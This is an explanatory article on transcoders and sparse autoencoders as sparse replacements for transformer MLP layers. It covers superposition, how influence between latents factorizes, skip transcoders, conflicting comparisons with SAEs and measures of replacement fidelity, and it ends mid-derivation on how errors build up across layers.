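# Transcoders and other sparse replacements for neural network layers, and whether they can capture features spread across layers

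## Why researchers replace parts of a network with sparse approximations

A neural network is a chain of matrix multiplications and simple nonlinear functions. Engineers choose its layout, but training sets the numbers in the matrices, often billions of them, and nobody specifies what those numbers are for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out by studying the computations inside a trained network as well as its inputs and outputs.

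Researchers often train a second network to imitate part of the original network, usually a component called an MLP layer. The imitation has more internal units than the part it replaces, but it is sparse, meaning that only a few of its units are active on any one input. Researchers hope that each unit will then have a meaning a person can state. They call such an imitation of an MLP layer a transcoder.

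### Inside a transformer block

Most of this research concerns transformers, the design behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds one vector, a list of $d$ numbers, for each token position. That vector starts out as a fixed code for the token and then passes through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on each position separately. Both add their output to the vector and leave the rest of it in place. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the block as

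$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h'),$$

omitting a normalization step that rescales the vectors. Since every layer only adds, the vector after any block equals the initial code plus the outputs of all the attention and MLP layers so far. This running vector is the residual stream.

The MLP layer consists of two matrices with a nonlinearity between them:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h') = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h' + b_1) + b_2.$$

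$W_1$ turns the $d$ numbers into a longer list, $\sigma$ acts on each entry of that list separately, and $W_2$ maps the result back to $d$ numbers. In the original transformer, $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The entries after $\sigma$ is applied are the layer's neurons. Many current models, including Meta's Llama 3, use a gated version in which each neuron's value is the product of two numbers computed from the input, but the structure is otherwise the same.

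The residual stream is a sum, so researchers can easily separate it into what each layer added. The nonlinearity inside an MLP layer prevents such a simple division of the layer's own computation.

### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

Noting what makes each neuron active mostly fails to explain a language model, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The essay *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* cites a study in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an older model. The explanations captured more than half of the variance in activity for only 5,203 neurons, under 2 percent of the total.

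Neurons may be easier to interpret than such counts suggest. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested neurons of Google's Gemma 3 4B model and found them about as interpretable as a transcoder's units when judged by their strongest activations, but less interpretable when the test also included weaker ones. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) had found a similar pattern in very small networks, where many neurons had one main input with a large weight and a few secondary inputs with small weights. The strongest activations of such a neuron come almost entirely from the main input, while the weaker ones come from a mixture of inputs.

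### Superposition

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents or computes, such as "this text is in French". The explanation assumes that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and that the network adds a multiple of that direction whenever the feature is present. A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. A network in superposition represents more than $d$ features, so their directions can't all be perpendicular.

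Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a case small enough to do by hand. Take three features and a plane, which has two dimensions, and place three directions $w_1, w_2, w_3$ of length 1 at angles of 120 degrees to each other. The inner product of any two is $-\tfrac12$. If the features have strengths $x_1, x_2, x_3$, none of them negative, the stored vector is $h = x_1w_1 + x_2w_2 + x_3w_3$. To read out the first feature, take the inner product of $h$ with $w_1$:

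$$w_1 \cdot h = x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2 - \tfrac12 x_3.$$

The last two terms are interference from the other features. How much they matter depends on how many features are active at once:

| Strengths $(x_1, x_2, x_3)$ | Three readouts | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| (1, 1, 0) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, all the interference is negative, so the ReLU removes it and the readout is exact. When two are active, the readout recovers the right features at half their strength. When three are active, their directions cancel, and the readout is the same as for an input with no active features.

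So the scheme works better the less often features occur together. If each of the three features is present independently 1 percent of the time, about 1 in 100 of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. If each is present half of the time, 57 in 100 do. Elhage and colleagues saw the effect of this in small networks they trained. Given five features and two dimensions, a network represented all five when features were rare, but only the two most important, in perpendicular directions, when features were common. Triangles like the one above also appeared in their trained networks. Larger spaces can hold many more features with little interference, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

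Superposition implies polysemantic neurons, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. For example, two features can lie on perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though the features don't overlap. Training can also favor polysemantic neurons directly, because they can lower the loss. Bricken and colleagues consider a single on-off neuron and four equally likely features that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next token. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models.

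### Storing features and computing them

The triangle is an example of storage, where the strengths of the features are given and only have to be written down and read back. An MLP layer also computes new features. For example, it can combine "the previous word is *New*" and "the current word is *York*" into a feature that was not in the residual stream before. It needs its neurons and their nonlinearity to do this.

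Elhage and colleagues showed that neurons can share computation. They trained networks with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 inputs. Computing an absolute value directly takes two neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs, so without sharing, 40 neurons could handle only 20 inputs. When the inputs were sparse enough, the networks represented more features than they had neurons, and their outputs were useful approximations.

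However, computing features takes many more dimensions than storing them. Shi and colleagues review a result by Adler and Shavit on yes-or-no features. If only a few features are present at a time, the number of dimensions needed to store $n$ of them grows like $\log n$. Computing $n$ new features, each of which is true when a particular pair of inputs is true, takes a width of at least about $\sqrt{n \log n}$. For a million features, ignoring constant factors and using logarithms to base 2, that is 20 dimensions for storage and roughly 4,500 for computation. The bound applies to networks of fixed depth and precision that must be able to handle any assignment of pairs to outputs. A network built for one task may need less.

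Researchers can also easily misjudge whether a trained network computes in this shared way if they look only at its error. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse inputs. Its error was lower than that of a network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest, so Braun and colleagues concluded that it computed more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues later showed that the training target had included a linear combination of the inputs, and that the advantage disappeared without it. A third group did train a network that shared its neurons, using 5 to 7 for each input, but only after changing the loss to penalize large errors more heavily.

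### Sparse autoencoders

If features are in superposition, one would like to recover their directions without knowing in advance what they are. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds an activation vector $h$ from a few entries of a large learned dictionary:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

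The vector $z$ is much longer than $h$. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that this latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat h$. Training minimizes

$$\|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

on average over a large body of text. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' activations, and the number $\lambda$ sets how heavily it counts.

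Researchers want to keep L0, the average number of latents active per token, small. But a count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient-based training can't reduce it directly, and researchers penalize the sum of the latents' activations instead. Training could lower this penalty without making anything sparser by shrinking every latent's activation and lengthening its direction to compensate, so researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1.

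In the triangle example, an SAE with three latents could use $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ both to read and to write, and it would exactly rebuild any vector with one active feature. Real dictionaries are far larger. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion activation vectors from an MLP layer with 512 neurons, and the largest had 131,072 latents.

Many papers call these latents features, which assumes that the latents in the dictionary match features of the original network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes this match as the aim of training, but there are good reasons not to assume that training achieves it. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same SAE twice from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the latents recur. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random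 starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

### From describing a layer to imitating it

Even a perfect SAE would leave a network's computations unexplained because, as *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) points out, its training objective concerns one layer's activations in isolation, not the operations that produced them. Researchers can train one SAE on an MLP layer's inputs and another on its outputs, but the two resulting lists of latents don't explain how the layer computes its outputs from its inputs.

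*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the problem with Polish surnames. Suppose a latent before the layer is active on Polish surnames, and an experiment on one sentence shows that it helps activate a latent after the layer. Because the strength of the connection changes with the input, the experiment cannot show whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether the later latent is inactive in some sentences where the Polish surname latent is active.

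How strongly one feature affects another through an MLP layer can depend on the input. For example, a neuron might compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1.5)$, where $a$ is 1 if one property is present and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is defined the same way for a second property. A small increase in $a$ raises the output by the same amount when both properties are present, but has no effect when only the first is. A latent after the MLP layer typically depends on very many neurons, each with its own threshold. Averaging over many inputs gives a single strength for the connection but loses the effect on any particular input.

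A transcoder approximates the function an MLP layer computes. It takes the same input as the layer and is trained to reproduce the layer's output. Its latents therefore replace the layer's neurons, and because only a few are active at a time, researchers can hope to follow the steps from input to output.

A sparse replacement never imitates the original exactly, so researchers need to ask what an approximate match shows. Shi and colleagues distinguish the claim that the network still behaves the same after the swap from the claim that the replacement correctly predicts what happens inside the original, including under changes not used to fit it. Evidence for the first claim does not establish the second, because two different calculations can give nearly the same answers on every input anyone has tried.

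A transcoder for one layer learns only from that layer's inputs and outputs, but a network may compute a feature across several layers. Neurons in each of these layers may contribute a part, so that no single layer contains the whole feature. Researchers call this cross-layer superposition. It raises the question of whether replacing layers one at a time can reveal such features.

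## How a transcoder replaces one MLP layer

A transcoder is also an MLP layer, but its hidden layer is wider and is trained to be sparse. Its input and output vectors are as dense as those of the original layer. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) stresses this difference between transcoders and methods that also make the inputs and outputs sparse.

### From input to output

Let $x$ be the vector that enters the original MLP layer, which is the residual stream after the normalization step. The transcoder computes

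$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each latent $i$ has an encoder vector $e_i$ (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), a bias $b_i$ and a decoder vector $d_i$ (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$). The same equations for single latents are

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i.$$

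A latent's encoder vector and bias determine how active it is, and its decoder vector is the direction it adds to the output.

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and a latent has encoder vector (1, 2), bias −1 and decoder vector (0.6, 0.8). On the input (2, 1), the latent's activation is ReLU(2 + 2 − 1) = 3, so it adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4) to the transcoder's output. A second latent, with encoder vector (−1, 1) and no bias, has the value −1 before the ReLU. The ReLU sets this value to zero, so the second latent adds nothing.

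During training the original network stays fixed. Researchers run text through it, record what enters and leaves the MLP layer, and adjust the transcoder to minimize

$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

If the original layer's output in the example is (2, 2.4) and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is zero, the squared error is 0.04. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the sparsity penalty is 0.03.

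Dunefsky and colleagues, who were the first to study transcoders in detail, used transcoders with 32 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so each of its transcoders had 24,576 latents, compared with 3,072 neurons in the original MLP layer. Training each transcoder on 60 million tokens took between half an hour and three and a half hours on one GPU. Researchers now use larger transcoders. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses Qwen-3 transcoders that have 163,840 latents per layer.

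An SAE for the same layer's output $y = \mathrm{MLP}(x)$ has the same equations and penalty as the transcoder, but $y$ is both its input and its target, so it only has to express $y$ with a few latents. It can't replace the layer, because the original layer has to run to produce $y$. The transcoder takes only $x$ as input and has to compute $y$ from it.

An SAE reads and writes in the same space, so researchers commonly start training with each encoder vector equal to its decoder vector. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) dropped this step for the transcoders in *Gemma Scope*, a large collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, because an MLP layer's input and output are in different spaces.

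### Why the influence between latents factorizes

Suppose that latent $i$ belongs to the transcoder of one layer and latent $j$ to the transcoder of a later layer, and a researcher wants to know how much $i$ contributes to $j$ at the same token position. Before its ReLU, latent $j$ has the value $e_j \cdot x' + b_j$, where $x'$ is the input to the later MLP layer. Leaving normalization aside for now, $x'$ is the residual stream, which is the sum of the token's initial code and the outputs of all earlier layers. One of those outputs comes from the earlier MLP layer. Replace it with the transcoder's output, and it becomes a sum over latents, one of which is $z_i d_i$. The dot product of $e_j$ with a sum is the sum of the separate dot products, so

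$$e_j \cdot x' + b_j = z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j) + (\text{contributions of everything else}) + b_j.$$

The contribution of $i$ to $j$ is the product of the activation $z_i$, which depends on the input, and $d_i \cdot e_j$, which depends only on the weights.

In the example, latent $i$ has decoder vector (0.6, 0.8) and activation 3. If latent $j$ has encoder vector (1, 0.5), the dot product is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, and the contribution is 3 × 1 = 3. On an input where latent $i$ has activation 1.5, the dot product is still 1, so the contribution is 1.5.

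SAEs don't allow this, because the original layer's neurons lie between the latents before and after it. In a transcoder, the nonlinearity is inside the latents, so only additions and a dot product connect the output of one latent to the input of the next. This solves part of the problem with Polish surnames. A researcher can check whether English surnames would also activate a later latent by computing the dot product of an English-surname latent's decoder vector and the later latent's encoder vector, without running any text.

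Dunefsky and colleagues apply the same idea to the vocabulary. They take the dot product of a latent's encoder vector with each token's embedding, which gives the token's direct effect on the latent. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were *oglu*, *owsky*, *zyk*, *chenko* and *kowski*, which are endings of Eastern European and Turkish surnames.

### What the derivation holds fixed

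The formula gives the contribution to latent $j$ before its ReLU, so it describes a change in latent $j$'s activation only if latent $j$ is active. Suppose latent $j$ has bias −2.5 and everything else contributes 0.5. When latent $i$ contributes 3, the total is 1 and latent $j$ is active. When latent $i$ contributes 1.5, the total is −0.5, so latent $j$ stays at zero even though the contribution is positive. The weights alone are therefore not enough to tell which inputs activate latent $j$.

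Normalization divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size, which depends on everything in it. Dunefsky and colleagues compute this number on the prompt they are studying and treat it as a constant.

They also hold attention patterns fixed. An attention head copies information from one token position to another, and its contribution to latent $j$ is

$$a \,\big(e_j \cdot W_{OV}\, x_s\big),$$

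where $x_s$ is the vector at the source position, $W_{OV}$ is the matrix that the head applies to it, and $a$ is the attention score, which measures how strongly the head attends to that position. The second factor is linear in $x_s$, so a researcher can split it up by latents as before. But the network computes $a$ from the residual stream too, in a nonlinear way. With $a$ fixed, the analysis covers what the head copied and leaves out why it attended to that position.

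The formula covers only the direct path, but latent $i$ can also affect latent $j$ through a latent $k$ in a layer between them. If $k$ is active, a change in its input changes its activation by the same amount, so the contribution along this path is $z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_k)(d_k \cdot e_j)$. Dunefsky and colleagues trace such paths backward from a chosen latent. At each step, they compute the contributions of all earlier latents and attention heads and keep only the largest ones. They then merge the paths into a graph for that prompt.

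Researchers need activations on real inputs, as well as dot products, to tell which connections the network uses. In GPT-2 small, 24,576 decoder vectors share 768 dimensions, so they can't all be perpendicular to the encoder vectors of unrelated latents. Some pairs will have large dot products even though the two latents are never active on the same text.

### Keeping most latents inactive

The L1 penalty used by Dunefsky and colleagues, which is the sum of the activations, turns off unneeded latents but also makes the needed ones too weak. Suppose a single latent, with a decoder vector of length 1, would match the target exactly at activation 2. Training minimizes $(a-2)^2 + \lambda a$, which has its minimum at $a = 2 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the latent's activation is 1.8 instead of 2.

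Two other methods separate the choice of which latents are active from the question of how active they are. TopK keeps the $K$ largest values at each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold $\theta_i$, which training adjusts. Values above the threshold stay as they are, and values below it become zero. For three latents and two tokens, the methods give:

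| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Values before the nonlinearity | 2.0, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 |
| ReLU | 2.0, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.3, 0 |
| TopK with $K = 2$ | 2.0, 0.9, 0 | 0.4, 0.3, 0 |
| JumpReLU with all thresholds at 0.5 | 2.0, 0.9, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

TopK uses two latents for each token, even for token B, where all the values are small. JumpReLU can use more latents on some tokens than on others.

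With JumpReLU, researchers penalize the number of active latents directly. That count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so Lieberum and colleagues used an approximate gradient based on values very close to the threshold. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the successor for the Gemma 3 models, instead penalizes the squared difference between the number of active latents and a chosen target, such as 10 or 100, which lets researchers set the sparsity in advance.

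The choice among these three methods doesn't affect the factorization, because a change in an active latent's input changes its output by the same amount under each of them, as long as the set of active latents stays fixed.

### The skip transcoder

A sparse transcoder has difficulty with the parts of a layer's computation that are simply linear. While the set of active latents stays the same, a small change $\delta$ in the input changes the output by

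$$\sum_{i\ \text{active}} d_i\,(e_i \cdot \delta),$$

which is always a combination of the active latents' decoder vectors. In Pythia-410M, a language model whose residual stream has 1,024 dimensions, a transcoder with 44 active latents can thus change its output in at most 44 independent directions. The original layer has no such limit. If part of its function is a linear map that uses all 1,024 dimensions, the transcoder needs many active latents to imitate it, and the sparsity penalty works against this.

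Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a linear path from the input straight to the output:

$$\mathrm{TC}_{\text{skip}}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}\,x.$$

$W_{\text{skip}}$ starts at zero, and training adjusts it together with the latents. The latents can then specialize in what the linear map can't do.

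Adding the skip path reduces the error at a given sparsity. McDougall and colleagues trained transcoders for Gemma 3 with and without it, and those with it had a lower fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the squared error divided by the variance of the target. They also traced which latents led to the model's prediction on one prompt, and fewer latents accounted for a given share of the total influence when the transcoders had the skip path. Google DeepMind (2025) released skip transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

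The influence between latents still factorizes into an activation and a number that depends only on weights. If the path from latent $i$ to latent $j$ passes through the skip matrix of a layer in between, the contribution is $z_i\,(e_j \cdot W_{\text{skip}}\,d_i)$. However, $W_{\text{skip}}$ is dense and has no latents to label. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) says the skip path does not lower interpretability scores, but those scores cover only the latents, not the part of the layer's computation that the skip matrix takes over.

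### The first experiments

Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoders with SAEs on GPT-2 small (about 120 million parameters), Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. In each model they replaced the output of one MLP layer with either a transcoder's output or an SAE's reconstruction, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token on 3.2 million tokens of web text. They repeated this for several values of $\lambda$ to plot prediction loss against L0. The transcoders did as well as the SAEs or better in all three models, and the gap appeared to widen in the larger ones.

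The choice of learning rate favored transcoders in this comparison. To save computation, Dunefsky and colleagues tuned it on transcoders and then used the same value for the SAEs. They acknowledge that SAEs might have outperformed transcoders with better settings.

They also tested whether people can interpret the latents. They drew 50 latents at random from a transcoder for layer 15 of Pythia-410M and 50 from an SAE, shuffled them, and read the text that most activated each latent without knowing which dictionary the latent came from. For this test they used an SAE for the layer's input, because a transcoder also computes its latents' activations from that input. The two dictionaries were closely matched, with L0 of 44 and 48 and prediction losses of 3.35 and 3.36.

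| Judgment | Transcoder latents | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |

With samples of 50, a difference of three could easily be due to chance, so the test suggests that the SAE and the transcoder are about equally interpretable. A larger difference was that 16 of the SAE's interpretable latents seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the transcoder's.

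Dunefsky and colleagues also tested the factorized connections by picking latents at random from a transcoder in GPT-2 small and trying to work out what each responded to without reading any text that activated it. For one latent in layer 8, they traced the contributions on a single hidden prompt. At the current position, the contributing latents in the first layer had semicolons as their top tokens. At earlier positions, latents for an opening parenthesis, surnames and years such as 1973 and 1967 contributed. They guessed that the latent was active on semicolons inside citations. When they then read the text, the strongest examples included the semicolon in "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". Guessing before reading the examples makes it harder to fit the explanation to them.

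Dunefsky and colleagues' most detailed case is a behavior that Hanna and colleagues had already studied at the level of neurons. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small predicts two digits greater than 37, and Hanna and colleagues had found that MLP layer 10 plays a large part in this. Dunefsky and colleagues ran all 100 prompts of this form through a transcoder for that layer and selected the latents whose activations varied most across the prompts. These latents received information about the starting year through one attention head in layer 9. Each of the top three was active for starting years in a certain range and raised the probability of the years that follow.

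They then kept only the top $k$ latents, set the others to zero, and did the same with the layer's own neurons. With fewer than 24 units, the latents preserved more of the behavior than the neurons did, and a handful of latents preserved most of it. Performance dropped sharply when they added the 24th latent, which raised the probability of all two-digit years about equally. Even with all its latents, the transcoder performed worse than the original layer on this task. The latents give a shorter approximate description of what the layer does with years than the neurons do. This advantage may not hold in general, since Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder latents in later layers closely match single neurons.

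### Conflicting comparisons with SAEs

Lieberum and colleagues found the opposite on Gemma 2 2B. At the same L0, their transcoders increased the model's prediction loss more than SAEs for the MLP output did, in layers throughout the model. They listed four possible reasons without testing them. Transcoders may work less well on larger or more modern models, JumpReLU may help SAEs more than transcoders, other training details may favor one method, or one of the two groups may have made a coding error.

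Paulo and colleagues found that plain transcoders increased the prediction loss of Pythia-160M more than SAEs did, while skip transcoders increased it less. They also had a language model write an explanation for each latent and tested how well the explanation predicted the latent's activity. By this measure, transcoders were more interpretable than SAEs on average, with or without the skip path. The advantage was clearer than in the comparison by Dunefsky and colleagues, who judged 100 latents by hand and found the two methods nearly tied.

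One difference between the models is that Gemma 2 has gated MLP layers, whose neurons multiply two numbers. If both numbers grow from 1 to 2 to 3, their product grows from 1 to 4 to 9. The activation of a single ReLU latent grows in a straight line, so a transcoder needs several latents with different thresholds to approximate the curve. An SAE doesn't have this problem, because the original layer has already computed the products. But gating can't be the whole explanation, because plain transcoders also did worse than SAEs on Pythia-160M, which has ungated layers.

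Training probably matters too, because each group's setup favored the method that performed better in its comparison. Dunefsky and colleagues trained their SAEs on 60 million tokens, with a learning rate chosen for transcoders and without a method for reviving latents that had stopped activating. Lieberum and colleagues trained on at least 4 billion tokens, with a recipe developed for SAEs, and changed only two details for transcoders.

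Comparisons that train transcoders and SAEs in the same way tend to favor transcoders. *DifFRACT* (2026) compared the two on FLUX.1, an image-generation model, using identical architectures and training setups. At matched L0, the transcoders' reconstruction error was similar or modestly lower in all six places tested.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, compared the methods on a network where the correct answer is known. They trained a small language model on children's stories and built its MLP layers so that exactly 8 of 8,192 neurons are active at each token. An ideal dictionary for such a layer would consist of those neurons. They then trained a transcoder and an SAE on one layer, each with 8,192 latents and 8 active at a time:

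| | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, normalized | 0.010 | 0.038 |
| Average cosine similarity between a neuron's output direction and the closest latent's | 0.709 | 0.465 |

Interference between overlapping directions may explain why the SAE did worse, even though its input was the vector it had to rebuild. The SAE has to work out which 8 neurons were active from the sum of their outputs, in a 256-dimensional space that holds 8,192 output directions. In the triangle of three features, the same kind of readout recovered two active features at only half their strength. The transcoder reads the layer's input instead. The original neurons computed their activations from that input with a matrix and a TopK step, so an exact solution exists for the transcoder.

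This also limits what the experiment shows about ordinary models. The layer has the same form as a TopK transcoder, whereas the MLP layers of GPT-2 and Gemma are dense. Korznikov and colleagues partly addressed this by changing the number of active latents so that the forms no longer matched exactly. The transcoder stayed ahead, by 0.661 to 0.378 with 4 active latents, but the target layer was still sparse. Even when an exact solution was available, the transcoder's latents aligned only moderately with the true neurons.

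Plain transcoders most likely do have a handicap on dense layers, because a few latents can't reproduce a layer's linear part. This handicap probably didn't show in the first experiments because the SAEs were poorly tuned. Adding a skip path removed the handicap on Pythia-160M, which is consistent with this explanation. No experiment here changes the gating, the sparsity method and the training recipe one at a time on the same model, so how much each contributes is unknown.

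A researcher studying how a network computes might reasonably accept a somewhat larger error from a transcoder than from an SAE, because an SAE on a layer's output leaves the original layer in place and unexplained. How much larger is hard to judge from these tests, because they replace only one layer at a time, and errors can add up when transcoders replace every MLP layer at once.

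## How close the match is and how errors build up across layers

Researchers accept a transcoder if it matches its layer closely enough. They can compare the transcoder's output with the layer's, or compare the whole network's predictions with and without the replacement, and they can replace one layer or all of them. Whether a transcoder counts as close enough often depends on these choices.

### Measures of a match

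The usual measure for a single layer is FVU. If $y$ is the layer's output, $\hat y$ is the transcoder's output and $\bar y$ is the average of $y$ over many tokens, then

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-\hat y\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-\bar y\|^2}.$$

A perfect transcoder has an FVU of 0, and one that always outputs the average has an FVU of 1. Many papers instead report $1 - \mathrm{FVU}$, called explained variance or $R^2$. For example, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) gives $R^2$ values mostly between 0.89 and 0.95 for CLIP, an image-recognition model, which correspond to FVUs of about 0.05 to 0.11.

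Some papers also divide the average length of the error by the average length of the output. This ratio can make a poor match look good. Suppose the output is (10, 1) on half of the tokens and (10, −1) on the rest, and the transcoder always outputs (10, 0). It misses all the variation between tokens, so its FVU is 1, but its error is only about a tenth as long as the output. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports both measures. The length ratio is below 0.3 for every replaced layer, but the explained variance may be only slightly above 0.6.

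Other measures compare the predictions of the whole network before and after the swap. Prediction loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a text, and researchers report how much it rises. KL divergence compares all the probabilities. If the original model gives token $i$ probability $p_i$ and the replacement gives it $q_i$, the divergence is

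$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

Top-token agreement is the share of predictions in which both models rank the same token first. The three can disagree on a single prediction. Suppose the original model gives tokens A, B and C the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and A is the actual next token:

| Replacement's probabilities for A, B, C | Rise in loss | KL divergence | Same top token |
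|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 0 | 0.42 | yes |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.02 | no |

The first replacement swaps the probabilities of B and C, which changes neither the loss nor the top token. The second is close to the original overall, but it changes the top token. Over a long text, the rise in loss and the KL divergence get closer. Their averages are equal if tokens occur exactly as often as the original model predicts.

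*Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) replaced every MLP layer of a 410-million-parameter model of cell data with transcoders. This raised the model's loss somewhat, but far less than removing the MLP layers did. The comparison is a weak test, because transcoders could do better than having no MLP layers and still miss much of what those layers do.

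Top-token agreement depends heavily on the choice of prompts. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement for a language model with 0.6 billion parameters agreed with the original on 98.7 percent of tokens in prompts from the task under study. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tested replacements on varied text and kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. Their best replacement for an 18-layer model agreed with the original about half the time. The models and replacements also differ, but the selection of tokens alone would lower the second figure, because even a fairly large error leaves the top token unchanged when the original is very confident.

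### Small errors that change the prediction

FVU weights every direction of the output by how much it varies. Later layers may weight the directions quite differently.

Suppose a layer's output has two independent coordinates. The first is 10 or −10 and the second is 1 or −1, with each value equally likely, so their variances are 100 and 1. The network uses only the second coordinate to choose between "is" and "are". It gives "is" a probability of 98 percent when that coordinate is 1 and 2 percent when it is −1. A transcoder that copies the first coordinate and always outputs 0 for the second has an FVU of 1/101, or about 0.01. But the network then gives each word a probability of 50 percent, and the KL divergence is 0.60. A transcoder that copies the second coordinate and always outputs 0 for the first has an FVU of 0.99 but leaves the predictions unchanged.

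A transcoder may miss rare features for the same reason. If a feature adds a vector of length 10 on one token in 10,000, it contributes only about 0.01 to the variance. Leaving it out barely raises FVU, even if the prediction depends on it whenever it appears.

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs to minimize the KL divergence between the original network's predictions and its predictions with the SAE's output inserted, instead of the squared error. These end-to-end SAEs preserved more of the network's performance than standard SAEs did, with fewer latents in total and fewer active at a time, and they were no less interpretable. Standard SAEs minimize squared error directly, so this result suggests that a low squared error is not the best guide to preserved behavior. Some of the standard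 SAEs' latents apparently captured variance that hardly affects the predictions.

Shabalin and Piotrowski draw the same distinction for transcoders, between "reconstruction" of a layer's output and "replacement" of the layer in the network. They found that a layer's own neurons, pruned and slightly adjusted, did better than transcoders on KL divergence but worse on FVU.

A drawback of training on the predictions is that the replaced layer no longer has to resemble the original, because later layers may turn a different activation into the same prediction. Partly for this reason, Ameisen and colleagues train their replacements to match the output of every MLP layer, hoping this makes them more likely to use the original's mechanisms.

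### How errors build up

A replacement model uses transcoders in place of all the MLP layers at once and keeps the original network's attention layers. The first transcoder receives the correct input but makes an error, so every later layer receives a slightly different input than it would in the original network.

To see how fast the difference can grow, let $x_\ell$ be the residual stream that enters block $\ell$ of the original network, at all token positions together, and let $f_\ell(x_\ell)$ be everything the block adds to it. In the replacement model the stream is $\hat x_\ell$, and the block with its transcoder adds $\hat f_\ell(\hat x_\ell)$. The difference after the block is

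$$\hat x_{\ell+1} - x_{\ell+1} = (\hat x_\ell - x_\ell) + \big[f_\ell(\hat x_\ell) - f_\ell(x_\ell)\big] + \big[\hat f_\ell(\hat x_\ell) - f_\ell(\hat x_\ell)\big].$$

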